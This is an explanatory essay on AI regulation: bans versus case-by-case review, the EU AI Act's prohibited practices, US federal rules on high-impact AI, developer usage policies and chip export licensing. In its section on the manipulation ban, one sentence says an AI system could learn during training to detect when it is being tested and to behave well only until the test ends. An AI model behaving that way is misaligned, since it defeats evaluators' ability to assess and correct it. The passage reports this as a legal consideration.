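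This happens even though half of the harmless deployments never apply. Each harmless application adds an average of 1.3, net of review, and each harmful one subtracts 2.5. Losing 35 harmless applications therefore lowers the total by 45.5, while avoiding 24 harmful ones raises it by 60.

The result depends on harmful applicants staying away. If 12 of them applied instead of 6, the presumption would do slightly worse than reviewing everything. If 19 applied, it would do worse than a ban, and if all 30 did, the total would be −29.5.

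Case-by-case review can deter owners of harmful products from applying if their chance of approval is low enough. Suppose an application costs $30,000 to prepare and an approved product earns its owner $100,000. The owner of a harmless product with a 90% chance of approval can expect to earn $90,000 and will apply. The owner of a harmful product with a 20% chance can expect only $20,000 and won't apply. But if rushed reviewers approve 40% of harmful products, that owner can expect $40,000 and will apply. Poor reviewing would then increase both the number of harmful products submitted and the share of them approved.

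Harmful products may also be more profitable, perhaps because their makers save money on safety. If approval were worth $200,000, the owner of a harmful product could expect $40,000 from applying, so even careful reviewers wouldn't deter them. Some owners may not know that their products are harmful, and those owners will apply as readily as anyone else.

In Baker and Raskolnikov's model in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, people who act only after a cautious regulator approves them gain from greater legal uncertainty. They risk little by applying, because they can choose not to proceed if refused, and an unpredictable regulator might approve them. A regulator that wants to deter harmful applicants should therefore make its refusals predictable and leave weak applicants worse off than if they had not applied.

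### Unknown harm rates and learning from cases

Regulators often won't know p. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that developers now deploy AI in situations that used to rely on human instinct, such as emergency response and acute medical triage, where there is no accident record to calculate from. People haven't agreed on an acceptable failure rate either. The paper proposes a structured public debate to set one, as experts once did for aviation. Such a debate might help settle how heavily to weigh H against B, but it wouldn't reveal how many deployments are harmful.

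Suppose a regulator thinks the harmful share is equally likely to be 5% or 55%. The average is 30%, and because the formulas are linear in p, the expected results are the same as before: −160 for allowing everything, 0 for banning everything and +16 for reviewing everything. The regulator should therefore review everything. But if it could find out which share was correct, it would allow everything at 5%, for +140, and ban everything at 55%, for 0. That averages +70, which is 54 more than reviewing everything, so the information is worth 54, slightly more than the cost of reviewing all 100 deployments.

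A few trial reviews could provide much of this information cheaply. With the careful reviewers, ten reviews would produce about one refusal if the share is 5% and about five if it is 55%. That difference would usually be enough to tell the two cases apart. The regulator would need to choose the ten at random, because volunteers may be safer than average.

An immediate ban produces no evidence of harm, at least from legal deployments. Allowing everything does, but only if someone records the harm, and only after people have suffered it. Case-by-case review also lets regulators learn which features make a deployment dangerous and later write rules based on them. In *Leegin*, the U.S. Supreme Court similarly expected courts to gain experience with the rule of reason and then give businesses more guidance.

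### Harm that nobody can undo

A large enough H can change which default is best even when harmful deployments are rare. If 5% are harmful and careful reviewers miss one in 100 deployments, allowing everything is best while H is below about 17, and review is best from there up to 121. Above 121, a ban is best because a single missed deployment does more damage than all the others are worth.

Easterbrook's reasons for tolerating doubtful practices don't apply to harm of this kind. New competitors can undo a monopoly, but a death caused by a faulty medical system is permanent, and a lawsuit can at most compensate the family. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) recounts that scholars including Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski favor regulating AI in advance partly because it can prevent harm instead of compensating for it afterwards.

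A legislature can repeal a ban, so when it is unsure about an irreversible harm, it can ban first and reconsider later, though it may never do so. The Supreme Court took 96 years to overrule its precedent against minimum resale prices, and Easterbrook notes that bans acquire supporters, including businesses that would face more competition without them. Courts may not help much, because precise rules leave them less room to adjust. *Rules and Reversibility* adds that judges applying such rules have little incentive to ask whether current conditions still justify them. A legislature that bans something as a precaution should therefore decide when it will review the evidence.

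Even a very large H doesn't always justify a ban. If a ban would itself cause deaths, for example by keeping a good diagnostic tool out of hospitals, B is large too.

### Delay

The model also leaves out the time a review takes. Suppose a review takes six months and every product in the category will be obsolete in two years. Deployments that wait for review lose a quarter of their useful life. In the original case, this cuts both the benefits of the cleared deployments and the harm from the missed ones by a quarter, and the total falls from +16 to −0.5, about the same as a ban. The FDA needed only two months to clear IDx-DR, an AI tool that detects eye disease, according to *The Illusory Normativity of Rights-Based AI Regulation* (2025). With a two-month delay, the total would be +10.5.

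Regulators could let products operate during the review, as the CFTC proposed in June 2026 for event contracts. In the original case this is much worse, with a total of −40.5, because all 30 harmful deployments run for six months before reviewers stop any of them. But if only 5% of deployments are harmful, letting them run during a six-month review gives about +106, compared with +71 if they wait. The default during a review should therefore depend on the category, as should the choice of whether to review at all.

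### Uses that are wrong whatever the balance

In the model, a large enough benefit can justify any harm. Some people reject this for certain uses of AI. For example, someone might think that an employer wrongs its staff by using software to infer their emotions, even if the software makes the office run better and nobody suffers measurable harm. On this view, the benefits don't count in the software's favor, and what matters is how many people it wrongs. If the harmful deployments in the original case are the ones that wrong people, allowing everything permits 30 of them, reviewing permits six and a ban permits none, so the ban is the best default however little the reviews cost.

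Lawmakers who accept this still have to decide how broad the ban should be. Schauer imagines a person who believes that torture is always wrong unless the victim is a torturer. That person might still support a ban on all torture, as the best way to prevent the kind they think is wrong. The choice to ban more than their moral belief requires depends on harms and benefits, even though the belief itself doesn't.

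The same could be true of emotion software. Suppose that monitoring employees is wrong only if they haven't freely agreed to it. Lawmakers might still ban it for everyone because officials can't tell which employees agreed freely and which were afraid to say no. That justification depends on how often officials would get it wrong, which an opponent can challenge with evidence. If lawmakers instead think all such monitoring is wrong, then in their view the ban catches no harmless cases, and an opponent can only dispute whether they are right.

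Rights can also count against a ban. An autistic person who uses emotion recognition software at home might reasonably object if a legislature extended the EU's workplace ban to private life, since the software could help them understand other people and no employer is there to abuse it.

When lawmakers have both kinds of reason for a ban, new evidence may remove only one of them. Proof that emotion software is accurate would resolve EU lawmakers' doubts about the science, but it might strengthen their worry about employers' power, because an employer that can read its employees' feelings has more power over them.

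## Writing a list of prohibited uses

Lawmakers must describe a banned use in words that officials can apply to future software. Article 5 of the EU AI Act is a detailed example. Eight of its bans have applied since February 2, 2025. Two more, on sexual images of real people made without their consent and on child sexual abuse material, took effect on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026).

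| Banned practice | What has to be true | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques distort behaviour and cause significant harm, or probably will | None listed |
| Exploiting vulnerable people | The system exploits someone's age, disability or social or economic situation, with the same distortion and harm | None listed |
| Social scoring | A score based on behaviour or personality leads to bad treatment that is disproportionate or in an unrelated area of life | None listed |
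| Predicting crimes by individuals | The prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits | Support for a human assessment based on verifiable facts |
| Scraping faces | AI collects facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras for a recognition database | None listed |
| Inferring emotions | The system is for a workplace or place of education | Medical or safety reasons |
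| Sorting people by sensitive traits | The system uses biometric data to infer race, politics, union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired data |
| Live facial recognition and similar identification | Police use it in public places | Searches for certain victims and suspects, and prevention of specific threats |
| Intimate images without consent (from December 2026) | The system makes realistic sexual or intimate material of an identifiable person | Explicit consent |
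| Child sexual abuse material (from December 2026) | The system generates or alters such material | Defences under national law |

Most of the bans apply both to companies that supply a system and to organisations that use it. According to the European Commission, an employer that uses software to infer its staff's emotions breaks the law even if the vendor's contract forbids that use. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and research before a product reaches the market, but it does cover real-world trials. A town that tests live facial recognition on volunteers at a carnival has to comply, unless it uses one of the Act's special testing schemes.

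### Emotion recognition, condition by condition

An official who suspects an employer of breaking the emotion recognition ban has to check that somebody is selling or using an AI system, that it infers emotions, that this happens at work or in education, and that no medical or safety reason applies. The official does not have to show that the software harmed anyone.

The second condition, that the system uses biometric data such as faces, voices or typing patterns, isn't in the ban's own wording. The European Commission takes it from the Act's separate definition of an "emotion recognition system", partly for consistency. If the EU's Court of Justice rejected this reading, software that infers employees' moods from the text of their emails could immediately become illegal.

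The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include job applicants, volunteers and the self-employed. In education, a person may choose to learn a language at home with an app that infers emotions, but a school may not require its students to use the same app. A university can track students' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, as long as the software doesn't also infer emotions such as anxiety.

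The medical and safety exception requires more judgment. A therapeutic use has to involve a certified medical device. Any use under the exception must also be strictly necessary and proportionate, and officials should ask whether something less intrusive would work. An employer generally can't monitor stress, for example, so a stress sensor could be illegal in its head office. It could use the same sensor in its chemical plant if stress would put someone handling dangerous chemicals at risk, but it couldn't use the readings to assess that person's performance.

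Some systems film employees incidentally. For example, cameras used to detect aggressive people at a football stadium will also film the security staff. The Commission considers these systems outside the ban because assessing staff isn't their main purpose, though the operator must make sure that staff aren't harmed as a result. This is sensible, but it requires the official to judge the operator's purpose as well as what the software does.

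The Commission tells officials to interpret Article 5 narrowly, because its bans restrict people's freedom and carry the highest fines. But for the ban on emotion recognition at work, it also tells them to read "emotions" and "workplace" broadly and the exception narrowly, which widens the ban. These instructions are hard to combine, so in a borderline case the employer's lawyer and the regulator could cite the guidelines for opposite readings.

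### Manipulation and "significant harm"

The manipulation ban also has four conditions, but they are much harder to prove. Someone must be selling or using an AI system that uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must be intended to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The resulting behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

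The company doesn't need to intend any of this. The European Commission gives the example of a chatbot that is meant to promote a healthy lifestyle but exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water. The ban applies if a heart attack is foreseeable and the company has taken no suitable precautions. A system could also learn deceptive behaviour during training, such as detecting when it is being tested and behaving well only until the test ends. Such a system may be illegal if it is likely to cause significant harm.

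By contrast, the Commission says the ban doesn't cover a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people quit smoking. Some users suffer stress and discomfort, but the Commission considers this temporary and outweighed by the long-term health benefits. The official therefore has to weigh benefits against harms, which a category ban was supposed to make unnecessary.

The Act doesn't define significant harm. The Commission suggests looking at how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it adds to other harms. Serious injuries count, but bruises are usually too minor. The Commission gives no minimum amount for financial harm. In its first annual review of the list, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), the Commission was still waiting to see how national authorities would interpret significant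 financial harm.

This ban probably doesn't cover small losses spread over many people. The Commission says scale matters, but also that the effect on each individual must be significant. A system that tricked a million people out of €5 each would do €5 million of damage and might still fall outside the ban, though consumer law could apply.

Every extra condition also gives the company another way to win. If an authority has an independent 90% chance of proving each of the four conditions, it will prove all four only 66% of the time. In practice, the authority will usually find it easy to show that a company is selling an AI system and much harder to show that the system changed somebody's decision.

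The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, agrees with the Commission that Article 5 "requires a case-by-case assessment". For emotion recognition, most of that assessment concerns facts like where the cameras point. For manipulation, it comes close to a full review of the product's merits, except that it happens after release and the authority has to prove a violation. The manipulation ban therefore works much like a system in which companies can release products without approval but face very large fines for violations.

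Even regulators can misstate the conditions when they summarise them. The Bundesnetzagentur's English guide gives the same conditions for the ban on exploiting vulnerable people as for the ban on manipulation, including the use of subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, but the Act requires no such technique for exploitation. A company whose toy openly dared children to do something dangerous could wrongly conclude from the guide that the toy was legal, although the guide elsewhere uses a similar toy as an example of what the ban covers.

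### Purpose, technique, capability or outcome

Lawmakers can define a prohibited category by what a system is for, how it works, what it can do, or what its use leads to, and Article 5 of the EU AI Act uses all four.

| Category drawn by | Example | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Inferring emotions at work | Systems that have harmed nobody yet, including accurate ones | The same software used on shoppers |
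| Technique | Indiscriminate scraping of faces | Every recognition database built this way, whatever its owner wants it for | Databases built another way |
| Capability | Image generators that can easily make nude images of real people and lack safeguards | General products whose makers never intended this use | Abilities that nobody could foresee, or that take significant technical changes to unlock |
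| Outcome | Manipulation that causes significant harm | Methods that lawmakers never thought of | Harm that is slow, small for each person or hard to trace |

A purpose is usually the easiest of these for an official to check, at least for software with only one use. The weakness of banning by purpose is that lawmakers have to name the purposes. The ban on inferring sensitive traits covers software that is supposed to identify people's race from their voices, but the European Commission says it doesn't cover software that sorts people by skin colour. Someone who wants to discriminate may find the second product just as useful.

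Categories based on technique go out of date in a different way. The scraping ban doesn't cover voice recordings, faces collected without AI, or databases completed before the ban began, although data protection law still applies to those databases. The ban therefore protects a company that built its database early from competitors that didn't. But officials can often establish how a database was made without predicting how anyone will use it.

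Banning uses by their outcomes comes closest to what lawmakers care about, so it is the best choice when nobody can predict the method. But officials can apply such a ban only once they have good evidence of harm, which tends to arrive late, so it gives weak protection against irreversible harm.

A pure capability ban would be the broadest. Banning every system able to infer emotions would take away the tool that an autistic person uses at home, and probably many general-purpose models as well. The lawmakers who wrote the 2026 additions avoided this by combining capability with purpose and safeguards. In the text published in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a supplier breaks the ban on intimate images in either of two cases:

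- Making such images without consent is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design makes them a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical changes, and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this and correct misuse.

A user breaks the ban only by using a system in order to make such images. Someone who generates one by accident doesn't break it, and neither does a designer who uses a poorly protected image generator for lawful work, even though the generator's supplier may be breaking the law by offering it.

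An app that advertises itself as a way to undress photos of classmates needs little analysis, but for a general image generator, the official has to judge the safeguards. The recitals (explanatory notes) of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) mention cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. To be adequate, the safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A generator that passes this year could therefore fail next year without changing, because its competitors' safeguards have improved.

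The drafters also settled many borderline cases in advance, which makes the ban longer but spares officials and companies later disputes. The ban covers realistic images of identifiable people, even in unrealistic settings, but not cartoons. It allows people to brighten an existing nude photo but not to alter it to expose more of the person. Doctors can use AI to produce intimate images for diagnosis or treatment when a patient cannot consent, for example in an emergency.

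In 2025, the European Commission described generating child sexual abuse material to train detection software as a common and legitimate practice. Under the new ban, a company that does this now appears to need a defence under national law, so whether the practice is legal could vary by country. The recitals do protect testing to check whether a system complies with the ban.

### How the list changes

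The Commission has to consider each year whether the list needs changing, but adding a ban takes a law passed by the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. This is slower than letting officials add bans, but it means elected politicians have to defend them.

The European Commission applies two tests to a proposed addition to the list. The practice must undermine EU values or fundamental rights and not already be on the list, and other EU laws must not fully cover it. The Commission used the second test when one country suggested banning AI systems intended to develop or spread malware. It thought existing laws, including those on cybersecurity, seemed to cover the risk, but it will keep monitoring the issue.

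For its first review of the bans, the Commission consulted member states and the public and examined reports of AI incidents. Most of the member states consulted saw no need for changes, largely because they had little experience with the bans. Slightly more than 10% of the 547 responses to a public consultation in the summer of 2025 suggested additions. The other responses are weak evidence of satisfaction with the list, because the Commission counted respondents who skipped the question as satisfied.

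The incident reports were more useful. The Commission sorted 3,791 reports from January 2024 to May 2025, mostly based on news coverage. It examined about 30% of them closely and found about two-thirds of those, or roughly 750, relevant to the list of bans. A few clear examples are enough to reveal a gap in the list, even though news coverage is a poor guide to how common a harm is and many of the incidents happened outside Europe. The Commission found one such gap for AI systems that make nude images of real people, including children.

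The Commission concluded that the existing manipulation ban doesn't cover systems that generate fake nude images, because they don't manipulate the victims into harmful behaviour. The images are deceptive and the harm is serious, but the victim may have done nothing at all. The drafters of the ban had described only harm that comes from manipulating people's behaviour.

However, the review didn't lead to the new ban. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that earlier in 2026, users of Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X, had generated thousands of nude images of people, including minors. Members of the European Parliament proposed a ban in March, according to the Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act*. They attached it to a bill on simplifying the AI Act that was already under negotiation. Parliament and the Council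 reached a political agreement on May 7, and the European Commission announced it that day in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). The Commission finished its review on May 20 and described the matter as a "potential regulatory gap" that it would analyse further.

The ban took effect about nine months after the Parliament's proposal. That is fast for EU legislation, but it depended on public outrage and a suitable bill. Less visible problems may wait much longer. Several respondents wanted to extend the emotion recognition ban to sensitive areas such as migration, where the people affected are unlikely to attract as much attention. The Commission declined for now because it had no empirical evidence that the existing duties for high-risk systems were inadequate. Such evidence could hardly have existed, since those duties had not yet begun to apply.

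The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* quotes Michael McNamara, one of the members who led work on the bill, calling the result an "outright ban on AI nudification apps". That description is fair for apps designed to nudify people, but for general image generators the result is closer to a duty to take precautions.

### Enforcement so far

Companies have had to obey the original bans since February 2025, but enforcement by the European Commission's AI Office and national authorities started only on August 2, 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). In May 2026, the Commission reported that member states were still choosing the responsible authorities and that practical experience was lacking. Its review cites no decision against any company under Article 5.

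This doesn't show that everyone complied. Some of the incidents in the Commission's review seemed to fall under the bans, including emotion recognition at work, though the reports don't establish that anyone broke EU law. There is no enforcement record yet from which to estimate how often officials catch violations, how long a case takes or how courts will interpret the conditions.

In late November 2026, 81 members of the European Parliament raised concerns that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing the new ban, The Brussels Times reports. Belgium's government has chosen its telecommunications regulator for the central role, but the Belgian parliament has not yet approved the necessary law or set a date for the vote.

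A country's delay may matter less for a product like Grok than for small apps. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, the AI Office generally supervises systems whose developer also makes the underlying general-purpose model, as well as systems built into very large online platforms. National authorities supervise most other suppliers and users, so a small company that builds a nudification app on somebody else's model could benefit most from the delay.

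Companies are also waiting for detailed advice. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines for the new ban until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's Swedish news item *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). The ban will have applied for more than five weeks by then. The guidelines for the original eight bans came out two days after those bans began to apply.

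### Developers' usage policies

AI developers also list prohibited uses in the usage policies that customers accept. A developer can change its list without a vote and enforce it by closing an account, without having to prove significant harm to a court. But the list applies only to the developer's own products, and a customer who dislikes the rules can look for another supplier.

Usage policies usually combine outright bans with conditional permission. In September 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, adopted a usage policy that forbids customers to use its models to develop weapons. The policy allows consumer products that give legal or medical advice only if a qualified professional reviews the advice and consumers know AI was involved. Under these conditions, the developer does not have to review every such product, but it has to trust customers to comply.

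Developers face the same drafting choices as legislatures. Until January 2024, OpenAI's policy banned "military and warfare" uses, a category defined by field. OpenAI then removed those words but kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons or harm people. The old wording was easy to apply but also excluded harmless work, such as helping a defence ministry protect its computers. The new wording permits that work but leads to more arguments about what counts as contributing to a weapon.

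### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department clashed over whether a supplier's list of prohibited uses should bind a government. The department wanted its AI contracts to permit any lawful use. Anthropic accepted most military work but insisted on fixed exclusions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement. He was also concerned that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. US agencies can legally buy many records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and a contract that allowed any lawful use would let them use AI to combine these records into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

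Department officials said they had no intention of using AI for either purpose. They objected to a private company deciding what the military may do, when Congress, the courts and the department's own rules already set limits. They also worried that a supplier might object in the middle of an operation.

If the contract permits any lawful use, its limits change whenever the law does, including when the government changes its own policies. If it has a fixed exclusion instead, someone has to decide which cases that covers. Suppose a drone chooses its own target but a soldier has ten seconds to call off the attack. Whether that weapon is "fully autonomous" is a question about what the category includes, like whether a stadium camera is monitoring the staff, and the two sides would have reason to answer it differently. The EU's list wouldn't settle the question, since the AI Act doesn't cover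 systems used exclusively for military purposes.

On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said his department would label the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March, arguing that the government was unlawfully punishing it for its views. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures on March 26. On April 8, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation under a different law while it considered the case. Both rulings were preliminary, and neither court decided whether a supplier's exclusions or the government's "any lawful use" terms make a better contract.

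## Letting a deployment out of a listed category

Lawmakers who list a category but don't want an absolute ban have to provide a way for individual deployments to get out of it. This can take reviewers almost no work, if the person responsible for the deployment just records that the list doesn't apply, or a lot of work, if officials investigate each claim.

### How US agencies take a use off the list

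The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for most US federal agencies' own use of AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo known as M-25-21. An AI use is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to a job. OMB lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and screening applicants for federal jobs.

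High-impact uses need safeguards. The agency has to test the system before deployment, write an impact assessment that an independent colleague reviews, monitor the results, train the operators, provide human oversight, let people appeal and take feedback from the public. If it doesn't do all this, it has to stop using the AI. There are three ways to avoid some or all of the work:

- An official determines in writing that the use doesn't meet the definition of high-impact, and notifies the agency's chief AI officer.
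- The chief AI officer waives one or more safeguards for a particular system, after a written risk assessment. It must find that the safeguard would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".
- The chief AI officer certifies a pilot of limited scale and duration. The agency should still apply the safeguards where practicable and, when possible, let people opt out.

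A determination means that a use was never high-impact, while a waiver is an exception for a use that is. Determinations are easier to make than they look because OMB's list covers only AI that "serves as a principal basis" for a decision, which is also the main condition in the definition of high-impact. An official who finds that the AI isn't a principal basis has therefore shown that the presumption never applied.

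### One hiring tool, step by step

Suppose an agency buys software that reads job applications and proposes which applicants to reject for lacking the minimum qualifications. In August 2026, Scott Kupor, the director of the government's personnel office, sent agencies advice on such tools, titled *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026). Under this advice, the agency first checks the list. Pre-employment screening is on it, so the agency must presume that the tool is high-impact.

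Next, the agency asks whether the tool's output is a principal basis for rejecting people. If an official reads the whole application, compares it with the requirements and records reasons that cite the applicant's own documents, the rejection is based mainly on the official's judgment and the tool is generally not high-impact. If the official repeats the tool's reasons without checking them, the tool is high-impact, even if the official signs the decision.

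The agency then writes down its conclusion. Kupor supplies a template with blanks for the tool, the workflow and the reasons. The agency should reconsider if the tool or workflow changes, or if an audit finds that officials aren't really reviewing the applications. Other hiring law still applies, so the agency has to check, for example, that the software applies veterans' preference correctly.

If the tool is a principal basis for a decision, the agency must apply the safeguards or get a waiver. For example, an agency that has to hire firefighters before the fire season might ask to skip public feedback. Its request would have to explain why collecting feedback would unacceptably impede critical operations, what other controls remain and how long the waiver should last.

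An official can probably fill in the template for a determination in an hour or two, but meeting its conditions takes much longer. If the agency receives 2,000 applications a year, spending ten minutes on each would take an official 333 hours, which may be most of the time the software was supposed to save. Spending one minute on each would take only 33 hours, but then the software would in effect be making the decisions. The agency therefore has a reason to promise ten minutes per application and spend one. Requiring officials to cite the applicant's documents helps a little, though the software can write the citations too.

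Kupor's office wants agencies to use more AI in hiring. It considers résumé screening generally not high-impact under these conditions, but its views don't bind OMB. Before the guidance came out, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had labeled its AI résumé-screening tool high-impact. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that ICE deployed the tool in January 2026 and had retired it by July.

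### The 2024 rules were stricter about determinations

OMB's previous memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Young, 2024), made it harder to take a use off the list. Only the chief AI officer could make that determination, and only with a documented risk assessment of the particular system. The officer had to report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to certify every year that it was still valid. Today any "appropriate agency official" can make the determination, OMB sees it only on request, and nobody has to recertify it. The chief AI officer can still overrule it at any time.

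The list also covered more in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that agencies then had to flag uses that "control or significantly influence" outcomes. A tool can significantly influence a decision without being a principal basis for it. But when agencies applied the 2024 memo's definitions, they also had to consider whether the AI was a principal basis, so the difference may have been smaller in practice.

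The test for waivers hasn't changed. The old and current memos word it identically, although *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) describes the current standard as more permissive.

The White House wanted to avoid "new layers of approvals", according to its fact sheet *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement*. It also redefined chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates". The chief AI officer, who can overrule a doubtful determination, is therefore also responsible for getting the agency to use more AI.

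### How many uses have left the list

Forty-one agencies reported 3,611 AI uses in the 2025 inventory, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*. They labeled 445 high-impact and another 110 "presumed high-impact" but determined not to be. The inventory doesn't show how many of the 445 were on OMB's list, since a use can be high-impact without being on it. If the labels are all correct, agencies originally presumed between 110 and 555 uses to be high-impact. The 110 they let out of the category were about a fifth of the total if it was 555, and a larger share if it was lower.

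The number of waivers is even less clear, because agencies report them separately from the inventory. In April 2026, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* described the Energy Department as one of the only agencies with a waiver in use, for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had labeled the tool not high-impact, so it shouldn't have needed a waiver. The Labor Department said it didn't expect to issue any, and Langevin lists Homeland Security's waivers as undisclosed.

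Agencies probably prefer determinations because they require less work and remove every safeguard at once. But some agencies may have skipped the safeguards without getting waivers. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put the safeguards in place, and several have since filled in the gaps.

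Agencies also seem to interpret "high-impact" very differently. The Department of Veterans Affairs applied the label to 215 of its 367 uses, including a call-center voicebot, according to Government Executive (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services applied it to two of 447. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, which explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

Some agencies changed their labels around the April deadline. The Energy Department decided that two Microsoft Copilot assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory were not high-impact after all, which sounds reasonable for general office software. Customs and Border Protection's downgrade of its mobile identity tool for travelers is harder to judge, because FedScoop found that the agency gave no reason and deleted the information it had previously published about safeguards. ICE moved a license-plate reader back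 to pilot status, though it had been operational since September 2025.

M-25-21 requires agencies to publish a summary of every determination and the reasons for it. But OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) sets a procedure and a deadline only for waivers. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) covered determinations too.

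### The EU lets suppliers assess themselves

Annex III of the EU AI Act lists high-risk uses in fields such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. A supplier can take its own system off this list under Article 6(3) if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. In the amended text published in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the exemption applies if the system is meant to do one of the following:

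- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of something a person has already done
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment that is on the list

Under EU law, a system that profiles people is always high-risk, and profiling means using software to evaluate personal characteristics, such as someone's performance at work. The hiring tool would almost certainly count because it evaluates applicants' qualifications, and it would stay on the list however carefully a person checked its proposals. Software that only converts résumés into a standard format could qualify as performing a narrow procedural task. The EU's test is stricter on the hiring tool than the American one, but officials can apply the EU test by looking at the software, without finding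 out how long someone spends reading each application.

The supplier must document its assessment before selling the system, show it to the authorities if they ask, and register the system in an EU database. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed dropping registration for exempt systems. It argued that these systems pose no significant risk, so making suppliers register them would be a "disproportionate compliance burden" (reproduced in Fernández Hernández, 2025, *Modificacion del RIA*).

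That argument assumes that suppliers have assessed their systems correctly. Parliament and the Council rejected the proposal, and the final law keeps registration but asks for less information, according to the legal alert *Digital Omnibus on AI: the trilogue deal is done* (2026). Keeping registration seems right, because authorities can't ask for the assessment of a system they don't know exists. If a register listed 2,000 exempt systems, they could check 100 of them in about one staff-year, at 18 hours each.

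Nobody knows yet how many suppliers will use the exemption, because the duties for Annex III systems start only in December 2027. The Commission was supposed to publish guidelines with examples by February 2026, but Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the guidelines were still in draft in July. The Commission can add grounds for exemption if it has concrete evidence that they are safe, and it must delete any that prove too generous. Neither change requires a new law, whereas adding a ban to Article 5 does.

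### Export licences for AI chips

"Presumption of denial" and "case-by-case review" are formal terms in US export licensing. Under either policy, a company needs a licence from the Commerce Department to sell advanced AI chips to China, but officials start out expecting to refuse only under a presumption of denial.

Until January 2026, applications to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China faced a presumption of denial. The Commerce Department then moved some chips to case-by-case review. A chip qualified if it scored below 21,000 on the department's measure of processing performance and its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 qualified, with a score of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's more powerful B200 scores about 36,000, so it remained under the presumption of denial.

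The seller also had to meet several conditions:

- The chip is on sale in the United States, and exports won't cause shortages or delays for American customers.
- Shipments of the chip to China don't exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States.
- An independent laboratory in the United States tests the chips before they go to China.
- The buyer screens its own customers and has adequate security, and the chips aren't for military use.

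Most of these are easier to check than whether a particular sale would help China's armed forces. But although the process is called case-by-case review, the volume limit is a quota for the whole category and has nothing to do with the merits of a particular sale. If a company has sold 400,000 chips in the United States, it can send 200,000 to China, and a harmless Chinese hospital that applies after that will be turned down.

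The Commerce Department consults the Defense, State and Energy Departments on licence applications. US law generally keeps the applications confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a presumption of denial works as a ban or whether case-by-case review has become a formality.

| Way out | Who decides | What they have to show | What the public sees | When it expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
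| US agency determination | An agency official; the chief AI officer can overrule | The AI isn't a principal basis for a significant decision | A summary with reasons, though some are missing | No fixed date |
| US agency waiver | The chief AI officer | A safeguard would increase risk or impede critical operations | A summary with reasons | Needs renewal every year |
| US agency pilot | The chief AI officer | The trial is small and short | Usually an inventory entry | When the pilot ends; no set maximum |
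| EU Article 6(3) exemption | The supplier | One of the four grounds applies, without profiling or significant risk | Usually a database entry, but not the full assessment | No fixed date |
| US chip export licence | The Commerce Department, with other departments | The applicant meets the conditions or overcomes the presumption | Very little | Usually after four years |

### Exits that are too easy or too hard

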